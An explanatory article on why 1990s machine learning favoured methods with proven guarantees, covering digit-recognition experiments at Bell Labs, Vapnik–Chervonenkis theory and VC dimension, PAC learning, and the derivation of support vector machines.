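# Why machine learning in the 1990s favoured convex optimisation and kernel methods with proven guarantees

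## What were machine learning researchers trying to do around 1990?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that studies programs that improve at a task by using examples, rather than following hand-written rules. From the mid-1990s to the late 2000s, much of its research favoured methods with mathematical guarantees. The leading one was the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that Boser, Guyon and Vapnik introduced in 1992. Training an SVM is a convex problem, which means, roughly, that a solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall. Theorems also limit how often such a classifier should err on new data. SVMs usually rely on a kernel, a function that compares two examples and lets a method built for flat boundaries draw curved ones. Neural networks had much weaker guarantees of both kinds. They fell out of favour over the same years and returned in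 the 2010s as the basis of most modern AI.

Much of the early evidence about both kinds of method comes from a single task, the reading of handwritten digits.

### Learning to read digits

In the late 1980s the US Postal Service wanted to automate the reading of ZIP codes, and a group at AT&T Bell Laboratories in New Jersey worked on recognising the digits. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989) used 9,298 handwritten digits from envelopes that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York, and a smaller number of printed ones. The computer received each digit as a list of 256 numbers, the grey values in a 16 by 16 grid, together with a label from 0 to 9. The aim was to find a function that takes such a list and returns the right label, even for handwriting that wasn't used to choose the function. It is nearly impossible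 to program such a function directly, because people recognise a 4 without effort but cannot say what makes it a 4. Supervised learning instead starts with a large family of candidate functions and picks one that fits the labelled examples.

The group split its digits into a training set of 9,840, which the learning procedure could use freely, and a test set of 2,707, which the group used only to measure the result.

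The standard vocabulary for this set-up comes from statistical learning theory, which, as von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, recount, began in Russia in the 1960s and became widely popular only in the 1990s, with the SVM. One of its founders, Vladimir Vapnik, had by then moved to Bell Laboratories. In 1991 Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, set the problem out for an audience of neural network researchers. Examples $(x, y)$ arrive independently of one another from a fixed but unknown probability distribution $P(x,y)$. The learner has a family of functions $f(x,w)$, one for each setting of the adjustable numbers $w$, the weights. A loss $L(y, f(x,w))$ scores each answer; the simplest loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The expected risk is the average loss over everything that $P$ can produce,

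$$R(w) = \int L(y, f(x,w))\, dP(x,y),$$

and the empirical risk is the average over the $n$ training examples,

$$R_{\text{emp}}(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(y_i, f(x_i,w)).$$

With the 0-or-1 loss, $R$ is the probability of misreading the next digit and $R_{\text{emp}}$ is the share of training digits that the function misreads. The Postal Service cared about $R$, which nobody can compute, because nobody knows $P$. A learner can compute $R_{\text{emp}}$, make it small, and hope that $R$ comes down with it. (In practice the training of a network minimises something smoother, such as the squared difference between the scores it gives and the scores it should give, since a bare count of mistakes gives no hint about which way to move the weights.)

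The 1989 network misread 1.1% of the training digits and 3.4% of the test digits. All the test mistakes were on handwriting, so the test error rate for handwritten digits alone works out at about 4.6%. Some gap between training and test error is normal, but when the gap is large, the function has overfitted, meaning that it fits accidents of the training set as well as the regularities. An extreme case is a lookup table that stores every training digit with its label, which has zero empirical risk but does no better than guessing on anything else. *Statistical Learning Theory*, a set of lecture slides by Bousquet, calls overfitting "artificially good agreement with the data" and points out that it can be detected only with data beyond the training set.

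Even the extra data help only if they come from the same distribution as the digits the machine will later have to read. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) showed this unintentionally when it ran a digit-reading competition. Its training digits came from paid census workers and its test digits from high school students, whom LeCun, Jackel and colleagues call "uncooperative" in *Learning Algorithms for Classification*. Many entrants had error rates below 1% on held-out digits from the training source but did much worse on the test. The Bell Laboratories group responded by mixing the two sources to make MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and a public test set of 10,000. Half of each set came from census workers and half from students, and no writer appears in both sets, as *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025) notes.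 MNIST became one of the most used test problems in the field.

### A linear classifier and a neural network

A linear classifier is about the simplest function anyone could try on these images. LeCun, Jackel and their co-workers fed it 20 by 20 pixels, so $x$ is a list of 400 numbers. For each digit $k$ it computes a score

$$s_k = w_k \cdot x + b_k,$$

which is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, and it answers with the digit whose score is highest. One can picture $w_k$ as a stencil, positive where ink speaks for the digit $k$ and negative where ink speaks against it. Ten stencils of 400 weights and ten constants make 4,010 adjustable numbers. On MNIST this classifier got 8.4% of the test digits wrong. The trouble is that the boundary between any two digits has to be flat in the space of pixels, while handwriting shifts and leans. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) describe the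 general difficulty: a good classifier must ignore large changes that do not matter, such as position, and react to small ones that do.

A neural network with one hidden layer puts an intermediate step between pixels and scores:

$$s = V\,\sigma(Ux + a) + c.$$

Here $U$ and $V$ are tables of weights, $a$ and $c$ are constants, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that squashes each number into a fixed range. Each row of $U$ produces one hidden unit, which is a weighted sum of pixels passed through $\sigma$. The last step is again a linear classifier, but its inputs are the hidden units, which are called learned features because training determines what they respond to. Without $\sigma$, the two tables would multiply into one, and the model would reduce to a linear classifier.

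Researchers set the weights by backpropagation, which a 1986 article in *Nature* by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had made famous. The program runs an image through the network, compares the output scores with the desired ones, and calculates how the error would change if each score rose slightly. The chain rule of calculus then gives the effect of each hidden unit on the error, and from that the effect of each weight in $U$. The program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and goes on to the next image or batch of images. With 300 hidden units, the network had about 123,300 weights and misread 1.6% of the MNIST test digits, about a fifth as many as the linear classifier misread.

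### Two different things to guarantee

A method can do badly because the training procedure fails to find the best weights in its family, or because it finds them but their low training error does not carry over to new digits. A theorem can rule out or limit either failure, and much of the argument in the following two decades depends on distinguishing the two theorems.

An optimisation guarantee means that a procedure reaches the lowest possible value of its objective, which is measured only on the training set. The linear classifier has this guarantee because, as LeCun and colleagues remark, the problem is linear, so its weights can be determined uniquely. The network with a hidden layer has no such guarantee. Two runs from different random starting weights can end with different final weights, and around 1990 nobody could tell whether much better ones existed. Yet the linear classifier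 made five times as many mistakes as the network, because even the best linear classifier can draw only linear boundaries between classes.

A statistical guarantee concerns the data still to come. Vapnik gave the typical form. With a stated probability, and for all settings of $w$ at once,

$$R(w) \le R_{\text{emp}}(w) + C,$$

where the margin of error $C$ shrinks as the number of examples grows in relation to the capacity of the family, which is to say how many different labellings it can fit. (Vapnik measured capacity by the VC dimension.) The words "for all settings of $w$ at once" deserve attention. The inequality holds for whatever weights the training happened to end on, so a network stuck in a poor valley enjoys exactly the same cover as one that found the best, and a classifier whose training problem has an exact solution gains no tighter bound from that fact. Either guarantee can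 hold without the other.

Neither of them guarantees low error. If examples are few and capacity is high, $C$ is so large that the inequality is true but useless, and Vapnik was explicit that even zero training error then guarantees nothing. This was a problem for neural networks. Le Cun and colleagues wrote in 1989 that a fully connected network powerful enough for digits would have far too many parameters to generalise correctly. They therefore made groups of units share weights, so that each group applied one small stencil all over the image. The resulting network, a convolutional network, had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 free parameters. A few years later the same laboratory trained the fully connected network, with its 123,300 weights, on 60,000 digits, and it generalised quite well. Part of the reason must be that there were six times as many examples. But the network still had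 about two weights for every training digit, and the group called its success "somewhat of a mystery". They called for better theory and conjectured that training begins with small weights, where the squashing function is nearly straight and the network behaves like a linear classifier of low capacity, and that the usable capacity grows only as the weights do.

Linear methods had come with guarantees for decades. In 1957, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a linear classifier that corrects its weights after each mistake. Hardt and Recht (2021) recount in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* that a theorem soon followed, showing that if some linear function separates the examples perfectly, the perceptron makes only a limited number of mistakes before it classifies them all correctly. A lesser-known result about its errors on new data came shortly afterwards. In 1990,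 the field lacked a method that could draw curved boundaries with similar guarantees.

### Small data, slow machines and many schools

Twelve friends of the researchers wrote the 1,200 digits in Bell Laboratories' first digit collection, which soon proved too easy. The ZIP code set that replaced it had about 7,000 handwritten training digits, and the group found itself "starved for training data". Its test set of 2,007 digits was also too small to separate close results. At 3% error a classifier misreads about 60 of them, and chance alone moves that count by seven or eight either way. Vapnik's 1991 paper compared several ways of controlling the capacity of one network on postal digits. Plain training gave 5.1% error, a special form of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) 4.1%, smoothing of the input 3.95%, and a scheme that fitted a separate local model around each test digit 3.3%. Vapnik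 concluded that large gains need new principles rather than minor changes to algorithms. The difference between 4.1% and 3.95% is three digits, which is within chance. The local scheme's lead is less likely to be chance, but local fitting did not change the error rate when the group later tried it on MNIST with a larger convolutional network.

Computing time limited what researchers could try. The 1989 network needed three days on a Sun workstation for thirty passes through its training set. By the mid-1990s, on a faster Sun machine, the linear classifier took half a day to train on MNIST, the fully connected network a week, and the largest single convolutional network, LeNet 5, twenty days. LeCun and colleagues estimated that LeNet 5 would have taken several months five years earlier. Researchers also had to choose the number of layers and units, and they could only test a new choice by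 training again. When each attempt could take a week, a training procedure that needed only one was clearly appealing.

Artificial intelligence had a poor reputation outside the laboratories. The boom of the 1980s had been based on expert systems, programs that apply rules supplied by human specialists. According to *Between the Booms*, a history of the period in Communications of the ACM, sales slumped, grants became harder to get, and combined attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak to a low around 1999. This loss of faith helped methods that learned from data. In speech recognition, for example, IBM had already made more progress with statistics and large collections of text than with linguists' rules.

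Some researchers did not expect theorems to guide machine learning. In *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science*, Langley (1988) judged most learning algorithms "too complex for formal analysis" and urged researchers to run controlled experiments. He added that comparisons of different methods on the same task were still rare. Shared datasets with a fixed test set, which make such comparisons easy, were new in the 1980s.

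There were also far more than two schools. Judea Pearl's 1988 book had established Bayesian networks, graphs whose arrows carry conditional probabilities, which let a program update its probability estimates as evidence comes in. Decision trees, another approach, sort examples through a sequence of simple questions. In a 1996 lecture surveying the field, published as *Inaugural Lecture Machine learning* (Gammerman, 2025), Alexander Gammerman listed neural networks, genetic algorithms, clustering and learning by analogy among its parallel lines of research, and named the SVM as a current interest. The lecture's main example was a Scottish hospital's file on 6,387 patients with abdominal pain, covering 135 yes-or-no symptoms and nine possible diagnoses. Senior consultants were right in 76% of cases, and a decision-tree method in 64%. A "simple Bayes" model reached 74%, even though it assumes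 that symptoms are independent of one another once the disease is known, which no doctor would accept.

Boosting attracted both theorists and neural network researchers. Robert Schapire proposed it in a theoretical paper in 1990 as a way to combine weaker classifiers into an accurate committee, with each trained on examples that were difficult for the earlier ones. Researchers at Bell Laboratories used it to combine three copies of the neural network LeNet 4, and the resulting 0.7% error on MNIST was the best in the group's comparison. The comparison's co-authors included Vapnik and Corinna Cortes, who had worked together on the SVM.

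Neural networks were still in fashion in the first half of the 1990s. Communications of the ACM describes them as new and exciting to computer scientists in the middle of the decade, and in 1996 NCR built the Bell Laboratories digit reader into its commercial cheque-reading machines. But by the late 1990s, according to LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, most of the machine learning community had abandoned neural networks, and it was commonly believed that simple gradient descent would get trapped in poor solutions. Within a few years kernel methods had their own textbooks and a yearly workshop at NIPS, the conference where Vapnik had presented risk minimisation in 1991. In an interview excerpted in Deep Dojo's *A Firsthand History of Deep Learning*, Geoffrey Hinton gave slightly different reasons for the change. Without mentioning theorems, he recalled that the rival methods were easier for a novice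 to apply and did as well or better on many problems.

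## What could be proved about errors on new data?

At NIPS in 1991, Vapnik presented an inequality that limits how far a classifier's expected risk can exceed its empirical risk. It came from work begun in Moscow almost thirty years earlier.

Without a theorem of this kind, a low empirical risk proves nothing about new digits. *Statistical Learning and Kernel Methods* (Schölkopf, 2000) shows that for any function that labels every training example correctly, and any set of test examples that do not occur in the training set, there is another function that agrees with the first on all the training examples and gives the opposite answer on all the test examples. Both have zero empirical risk, so the training data give no reason to prefer either. If the learner may choose from all possible functions, a perfect training score therefore carries no information about new digits. A proof has to start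 by restricting the family of functions before the data come in.

### A rule chosen after the fact

Elementary probability is enough for a single function fixed in advance. The function makes a mistake on each example independently with probability $R$, so by the law of large numbers its share of mistakes approaches $R$ as examples accumulate. But a learner chooses its function after seeing the data, picking whichever did best on them.

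Suppose that 1,000 rules label digits as odd or even by tossing a fair coin each time. Each rule has a 1 in 1,024 chance of labelling all ten training digits correctly, and the chance that at least one rule does so is about 62%. A learner that picks such a rule will have zero training error, but the rule will still be wrong on about half of new digits.

Vapnik, then a doctoral student, and Alexey Chervonenkis, a young engineer, began working on such questions in 1962 at what is now the Institute of Control Sciences. *Alexey Chervonenkis's Bibliography* (Gammerman and Vovk, 2015) recounts that the institute's director liked to set laboratories against each other, and let theirs study pattern recognition as a counterweight to a group that had started earlier. Vapnik and Chervonenkis's first attempt used no probability. They asked how many labelled examples a teacher must show before only one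 of $N$ candidate rules survives, and they hoped for a number near $\log N$, as in the puzzle of finding one counterfeit coin in a pile. A simple counterexample showed that this was too optimistic. Let $N-1$ of the rules each accept a different single point, and let the last rule accept nothing. If the last rule is the true one, each example eliminates at most one competitor, so the teacher may need $N-1$ examples.

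In March 1963 they turned to statistics and settled for less: an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$, with a small probability $\eta$ of failing even at that. A rule whose true error rate exceeds $\varepsilon$ labels $n$ independent examples correctly with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $N$ rules in the family, the probability that any of the bad ones gets through is at most $N(1-\varepsilon)^n$, and this drops to $\eta$ or below once

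$$n \ge \frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\eta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of rules. With $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ both at 0.05, a single rule needs 60 examples and a family of a million rules needs only 337.

Their colleagues, some of them distinguished, thought the $N$ was unnecessary. They argued that if every bad rule has at most a $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ chance of a perfect score, then so does the rule that the algorithm chooses. The coin-tossing rules show why this is wrong. Chervonenkis gave another example in a heated discussion with the mathematician Yakov Khurgin in the summer of 1965. The chance that a random passer-by in Moscow has syphilis may be 1 in 100,000, but it is much greater for someone in a venereal clinic there. Searching for the best rule, he said, "is like a trip to a venereal clinic". Khurgin objected that Vapnik and Chervonenkis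 were in effect demanding uniform convergence, and Chervonenkis agreed. According to Gammerman and Vovk, nobody had used the term in this context before.

Uniform convergence means that the largest gap anywhere in the family shrinks to nothing:

$$P\Big(\sup_w |R(w) - R_{\text{emp}}(w)| > \varepsilon\Big) \to 0 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty.$$

The symbol $\sup_w$ means the worst case over all settings of the weights, so the result holds for whichever function training produces.

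Vapnik (1999), in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory*, shows that a version of this demand is necessary, even though the learner uses only one function in the end. In what he calls the key theorem of the field, the function with the lowest training error approaches the best that the family can do, as data accumulate, if and only if a one-sided version of uniform convergence holds. The one-sided version counts only training errors that are too low. Vapnik concluded that any analysis of learning by minimising training error must be a worst-case analysis.

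### Counting labellings instead of functions

The formula with $\ln N$ gives no useful bound for a linear classifier, because its weights vary continuously and $N$ is infinite. In July 1966 Vapnik and Chervonenkis avoided this problem by counting the different labellings that a family of classifiers can produce on a finite set of points, rather than the classifiers themselves. Two lines that split the same ten points in the same way therefore count as one. The growth function $m(n)$ is the largest number of labellings that the family can produce on any $n$ points. With two classes, it is at most $2^n$.

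An infinite family of rules may produce only a small fraction of the possible labellings of a finite sample. The simplest example in Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, is the family of rules on a number line that accept everything up to some threshold. This family produces $n+1$ labellings of $n$ points, one for each place where the threshold can fall. For straight lines in the plane, where either side may be the positive one, a formula that Thomas Cover published in 1965 gives all 8 labellings of three points but only 14 of the 16 labellings of four. Lines produce at most 92 of the 1,024 labellings of ten points, and at most 9,902 of the roughly $10^{30}$ labellings of a hundred points.

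A family shatters a set of points if it can produce every possible labelling of them. The family's VC dimension $h$, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it shatters.

Lines in the plane can shatter three points that do not lie in a row. If all three have the same label, a line can pass to one side of them. Otherwise one point has a different label from the other two, and a line can cut off that corner of the triangle. Lines cannot shatter any four points. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, or on its edge, no line can separate it from the other three. Otherwise the four points form a quadrilateral, and no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair, because the diagonals cross and the crossing point would have to lie on both sides of the line. The VC dimension of lines in the plane is therefore three.

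The same holds with more inputs. Burges (1998), in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, proves that flat boundaries shatter a set of points exactly when the arrows from one of the points to all the others are linearly independent, meaning that no arrow is a combination of the rest. A space of $d$ dimensions can hold at most $d$ such arrows. Counting the starting point, the largest set that can be shattered has $d+1$ points, so a linear classifier on $d$ inputs has VC dimension $d+1$. For images of 20 by 20 pixels, a linear rule that separates one digit from the rest has $h = 401$.

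A linear rule's VC dimension equals its number of adjustable weights, but the two need not match for other rules. Burges repeats a counterexample by Esther Levin and John Denker in which the family has a single parameter $\alpha$ and labels a number $x$ by the sign of $\sin(\alpha x)$. However many points are taken from the sequence 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, and however they are labelled, some very large $\alpha$ gives $\sin(\alpha x)$ the right sign at every one, so the VC dimension is infinite. The family still fails on some sets of four points. For example, no $\alpha$ gives the signs plus, plus, minus, plus at 1, 2, 3 and 4. Counting weights is therefore an unreliable way to judge what a neural network can fit.

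By the summer of 1966 the two researchers suspected that growth functions come in only two kinds. Vapnik thought that this would be very hard to prove even if it were true, and Chervonenkis produced a proof two months later. If the VC dimension is infinite, $m(n) = 2^n$ for every $n$. If it is a finite number $h$, then

$$m(n) \le \sum_{j=0}^{h} \binom{n}{j},$$

which grows no faster than $n^h$. (They had a slightly weaker exponent at first; this sharp form dates from the early 1970s.) There is nothing in between, so once a family fails to shatter any set of some size, the labellings it can produce become a vanishing fraction of all labellings as the sample grows.

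### From labellings to a bound

In their 1971 proof, Vapnik and Chervonenkis first replace the true error, which nobody can observe, with the error on an imagined second sample of the same size $n$ as the training sample. If some function's training error differs from its true error by more than $\varepsilon$, then, unless $n$ is very small, there is at least an even chance that its training error also differs from its error on the second sample by $\varepsilon/2$ or more. The proof then only has to consider the $2n$ points in the two samples, which the family of functions can label in at most $m(2n)$ ways.

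Take one of these labellings. Since all the examples are independent and come from the same distribution, every way of dealing the $2n$ points into two halves is equally likely. A deal so lopsided that the error rates of the halves differ by $\varepsilon/2$ has probability at most $2e^{-\varepsilon^2 n/8}$. Multiplying by the number of labellings, and by two for the even chance, gives

$$P\Big(\sup_w |R(w) - R_{\text{emp}}(w)| > \varepsilon\Big) \le 4\, m(2n)\, e^{-\varepsilon^2 n/8}.$$

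This is the 1963 argument with $m(2n)$ in place of $N$. If $m$ grows like a power of $n$, the exponential factor eventually shrinks faster than $m(2n)$ grows, so the right-hand side goes to zero.

If the VC dimension is infinite, the method fails, and so must any other method meant to work for every distribution. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, published in 1989 by Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, showed why. Suppose the family shatters a set of points, each example is equally likely to be any of these points, and the learner has seen at most half of them. Every labelling of the unseen points is still consistent with some function in the family. Averaged over these functions, the learner's guesses on the unseen points are wrong half the time, so its overall error is at least 25%. If the family shatters sets of every size, this can happen however many examples the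 learner sees.

The note announcing the Moscow results was almost never published. Vapnik and Chervonenkis sent it in 1966 to the Doklady, the proceedings of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, hoping that Andrei Kolmogorov, the country's leading probabilist, would present it. Kolmogorov passed it to Boris Gnedenko. After a long silence, they traced it to Gnedenko, who told them their work was not statistics. Their institute's director presented the note instead in October 1967, and it was published in 1968 under "Cybernetics" rather than "Probability theory". Bottou (2013), in *In hindsight*, considers these three pages "the true beginnings of Statistical Learning Theory" and notes that the introduction already gives learning algorithms as the reason for wanting the theorem.

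Later versions have a better constant in the exponent and replace $m(2n)$ by a simple upper limit, $(2en/h)^h$. If one sets the right-hand side equal to $\eta$ and solves for $\varepsilon$, the result is the bound as Burges gives it. With probability at least $1-\eta$, for all $w$ at once,

$$R(w) \le R_{\text{emp}}(w) + \sqrt{\frac{h\,(\ln(2n/h)+1) - \ln(\eta/4)}{n}}.$$

Burges calls the square-root term the VC confidence. He dislikes "guaranteed risk", the older name for the whole right-hand side, because the right-hand side is a bound on a risk rather than a risk itself, and the bound holds only with a certain probability.

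With $\eta = 0.05$, the inequality holds for at least 95% of the training sets one might draw. A linear classifier with ten inputs has $h = 11$, and given 10,000 examples, its VC confidence is about 0.10. If it gets 3% of the training examples wrong, its user can claim an error rate of at most 13% on new data without setting aside any examples for testing.

With 999 inputs, $h$ is 1,000, and the same 10,000 examples give about 0.63. A perfect training score then guarantees only that the error rate is below 63%, a limit higher than the 50% error rate of tossing a coin. The user learns from the theorem only that the classifier has too many inputs for the amount of data.

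With $h = 11$ again but a million examples, the square root is about 0.012. A training error of 3% then means an error of at most 4.2% on new data, so the user can mostly ignore overfitting and work on reducing the training error, perhaps with a richer family. Using a hundred times more data has made the square root only about eight times smaller. These figures are upper bounds, and real gaps between training and test error are usually much smaller.

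A classifier that makes no training mistakes needs fewer examples for the same guarantee. The formula above requires about 1.5 million examples to guarantee a 1% error rate at $h = 11$. Blumer and colleagues' bound requires about 91,000 if some function in the family is exactly right and the learner finds one that fits the whole sample.

### What the theorem assumes

The training examples and the future examples must come independently from one fixed distribution. The distribution can otherwise be anything, and it does not appear in the formula. Vapnik (2000), in *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory*, saw this as the break with classical statistics in the tradition of Ronald Fisher. That tradition used the data only to estimate a few parameters and required the statistician to know the form of the relationship in advance, which nobody did for handwritten digits.

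The theorem holds for every distribution, including one where the labels are random and there is nothing to learn. Schölkopf discusses this case. A machine can reach zero training error on random labels only if its VC dimension is large, and the square root is then so large that the inequality still holds but permits any error rate.

The requirement of a single fixed distribution is hard to satisfy. In the digit-reading competition, the training digits came from census workers and the test digits from students, so the inequality would not have applied to the entrants for any value of $h$ or $n$. Independence is also doubtful when one person writes many of the digits, since a hundred sevens in the same hand give a learner less information than sevens from a hundred people. Neither problem can be detected from the inequality itself.

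### Choosing the capacity

Since the bound is the sum of the training error and the VC confidence, a learner can try to make the sum small instead of the training error alone. Vapnik and Chervonenkis called this structural risk minimisation and gave it a chapter in their 1974 book. Before looking at the data, the learner arranges its functions in nested families of increasing VC dimension, $S_1 \subset S_2 \subset S_3 \dots$. It then finds the function with the lowest training error in each family, adds the VC confidence for that family, and keeps the function with the smallest total. As the families grow, the lowest training error falls or stays the same, while the VC confidence rises.

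Suppose three nested families reach training errors of 12%, 5% and 3% on both a small sample and a large one. At $\eta = 0.05$ the totals are as follows.

| VC dimension | Training error | Bound with 10,000 examples | Bound with 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 12% | 22% | 13% |
| 101 | 5% | 30% | 8% |
| 1,001 | 3% | 66% | 12% |

The recipe selects the smallest family with 10,000 examples, despite that family's 12% training error, and the middle one with a million. (Strictly, the inequality now has to hold for all three families at once, so each can have only a third of $\eta$, but this changes the totals very little because $\eta$ is inside a logarithm.) Nobody has to choose the classifier's complexity beforehand or set aside data for choosing it.

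But the recipe needs a value of $h$, or at least an upper limit, for every family. Vapnik's 1991 paper showed that nested families of neural networks could be formed by varying the number of hidden units, the limit on the size of the weights (which weight decay effectively sets), or the amount of smoothing applied to the images beforehand. The paper presented the lower error rates on postal digits as evidence for the principle, but it gave no VC dimension for any of those networks and computed no bound for them. The theory gave a reason to restrict capacity, but the right amount of restriction still had to be found by experiment. Burges similarly cautions that a family with a higher VC dimension may well do better on new data than the one with the lowest bound, and where the bound is not tight he would decide by experiment.

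### Learning in a feasible number of steps

None of this takes account of computing time. Finding the lowest training error in the family counts as a single step in the recipe, however long it takes. Computer scientists started with computing time. In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) asked which concepts a machine could learn from examples in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so that doubling the size multiplies the work by some fixed factor rather than squaring it, as exponential growth would.

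The resulting definition later became known as PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct". An algorithm learns a class of concepts if, for every concept in the class and every distribution of examples, it has probability at least $1-\delta$ of finding a rule with error at most $\varepsilon$. It must do so in time polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the size of the problem. Valiant used a single parameter in place of both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ and, for the classes in his paper, required that the rule never accept anything it should reject. Like the Moscow theory, the definition allows any distribution, which Valiant described as "determined arbitrarily by nature".

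Blumer and colleagues give an example that a reader can check by hand. A man is of medium build if his weight and height each lie within certain limits, which the learner does not know. These limits form a rectangle on a chart of weight against height. The algorithm draws the smallest upright rectangle around the men labelled medium build in the sample, which only requires finding their minimum and maximum weight and height. This rectangle always lies inside the true one, so its only errors are in the border between the two. Suppose a strip along each side of the true rectangle is just wide enough to contain a share $\varepsilon/4$ of all men. If the sample includes at least one man from every strip, the border lies within the strips and the error is below $\varepsilon$. The probability that $n$ men all miss a given strip is at most $(1-\varepsilon/4)^n$, so $(4/\varepsilon)\ln(4/\delta)$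 examples are enough to keep the error below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. For 5% error with 95% probability, that is 351 men, however weights and heights are distributed.

Valiant proved that several classes of logical formulas are learnable in this sense, and also gave a reason why many others are not. With a good cipher, anyone who has the secret key can encode a message quickly, but an attacker who sees the coded versions of any messages they choose still cannot work out how to encode others. The cipher is therefore a function that is easy to compute but that the attacker cannot learn. The difficulty is finding a circuit that fits the examples, not collecting enough of them. There are only finitely many circuits of a given size, so by the $\ln N$ formula a moderate number of examples would be enough to single out a good approximation if such a circuit could be found.

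Blumer and colleagues joined the two theories by showing that a class is learnable in Valiant's sense if and only if its VC dimension grows at most polynomially with the number of inputs, $d$, and some fast algorithm, possibly randomised, finds a rule in the class that fits the sample. Linear classifiers meet both conditions. Their VC dimension is $d+1$, and linear programming, a standard, efficient optimisation method, finds a separating boundary whenever one exists. The older perceptron algorithm needs no more examples than linear programming, but it takes exponentially long on some data. For neural networks with hidden units, nobody had a comparably fast method guaranteed to find a fit.

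### From Moscow to New Jersey

The name "VC dimension" also comes from Blumer and colleagues, who introduced it in a 1986 conference version of their paper. Some people abroad already knew the theory by then, since the American mathematician Richard Dudley had reviewed the 1968 note enthusiastically and a book by Vapnik had appeared in English in 1982. Still, the Franklin Institute's *Vladimir Vapnik* dates the real recognition of the work to a long visit Vapnik made to the United States in 1989. He joined Bell Laboratories in 1990, according to the Institute of Control Sciences' *Vladimir N. Vapnik*, but the Franklin Institute's account puts his emigration in 1991. Chervonenkis stayed at the Moscow institute, where he had helped to build a system for mapping gold ore.

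At Bell Laboratories, Vapnik worked among people who had built working digit readers but had little theory. In the 1995 preface to the first edition of his book, he complains of repeatedly hearing at computer science conferences that complex theories do not work and simple algorithms do. He replied, "Nothing is more practical than a good theory." At the beginning of the decade, he had few practical results to support this. He later described the theory as purely theoretical until the 1990s. Its implications for images were discouraging, because each additional pixel raises the VC dimension of a linear classifier by one, giving $d+1$ for $d$ pixels. A result about flat boundaries that keep a wide margin from the data addressed this problem by showing that their capacity can be far below $d+1$.

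## How does a support vector machine work?

In its simplest form, a support vector machine separates two classes with a flat boundary. If one such boundary exists, so do infinitely many others, because a small enough shift or tilt leaves every training example on its correct side. These boundaries all have zero empirical risk, but some may do much worse than others on new data. The SVM picks the one with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example.

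Moguerza and Muñoz (2006), in *Support Vector Machines with Applications*, give an example of how much the choice of boundary can matter. They took 982 terms from 690 documents on library science or pattern recognition, and represented each term by 690 zeros and ones that record which documents contain it. They labelled each term with the subject in which more documents used it. Trained on 80% of the terms, Fisher's linear discriminant, a method from the 1930s, and a linear SVM each found a flat boundary that made no training mistakes. On the remaining terms, Fisher's boundary was wrong 31.4% of the time and the SVM's 3.0%. The task was easy for flat boundaries, since comparing two document counts is a linear rule, but both methods had that advantage.

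### Finding the widest margin

Suppose each of the $n$ training examples $x_i$ has a label $y_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$. The boundary consists of the points where $w \cdot x + b = 0$, and the classifier answers with the sign of $w \cdot x + b$. The distance from $x_i$ to the boundary is $|w \cdot x_i + b| / \|w\|$, where $\|w\|$ is the length of $w$. Multiplying $w$ and $b$ by the same positive number leaves the boundary where it is, so one can choose the scale at which the nearest example has $y_i(w \cdot x_i + b) = 1$. The margin is then $\gamma = 1/\|w\|$. (Burges and many others count the whole gap between the classes, which is twice as wide.) The widest margin therefore belongs to the shortest $w$:

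$$\min_{w,b}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i(w \cdot x_i + b) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i.$$

This is the primal problem. It is convex because the objective is bowl-shaped and each constraint removes everything on one side of a flat surface.

Burges's smallest example has a single input, with a positive example at 1 and a negative one at 2. The solution is $w = -2$ and $b = 3$, which puts the boundary at 1.5 and gives a margin of one half.

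### Why only the nearest examples matter

A second form of the problem has one unknown for each example instead of one for each input. To get it, one attaches a multiplier $\alpha_i \ge 0$ to each constraint, which acts as a price for violating it, and forms the Lagrangian

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 - \sum_i \alpha_i \big[\, y_i(w \cdot x_i + b) - 1 \,\big].$$

The solution is a minimum of $L$ in $w$ and $b$ and a maximum in the multipliers. Setting the derivatives with respect to $w$ and $b$ to zero gives

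$$w = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i y_i = 0.$$

Putting these back into $L$ eliminates $w$ and $b$ and leaves the dual problem:

$$\max_{\alpha}\ \sum_i \alpha_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} \alpha_i \alpha_j\, y_i y_j\, x_i \cdot x_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha_i \ge 0,\ \ \sum_i \alpha_i y_i = 0.$$

Because the primal is convex, the two problems lead to the same boundary. The theory of constrained optimisation adds that at the solution

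$$\alpha_i \big[\, y_i(w \cdot x_i + b) - 1 \,\big] = 0 \quad \text{for every } i.$$

If an example lies farther from the boundary than the margin, its bracket is positive, so its multiplier must be zero and it contributes nothing to $w$. Only examples exactly at the margin can have positive multipliers, and those that do are the support vectors. Training would give the same boundary if all the other examples were deleted, or moved without entering the gap.

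Burges compares the solution to a stiff sheet lying along the boundary, with each support vector pushing on it with force $\alpha_i$. The condition $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i = 0$ means the pushes from the two sides cancel, and the formula for $w$ ensures the sheet does not turn. In the example with points at 1 and 2, both forces equal 2.

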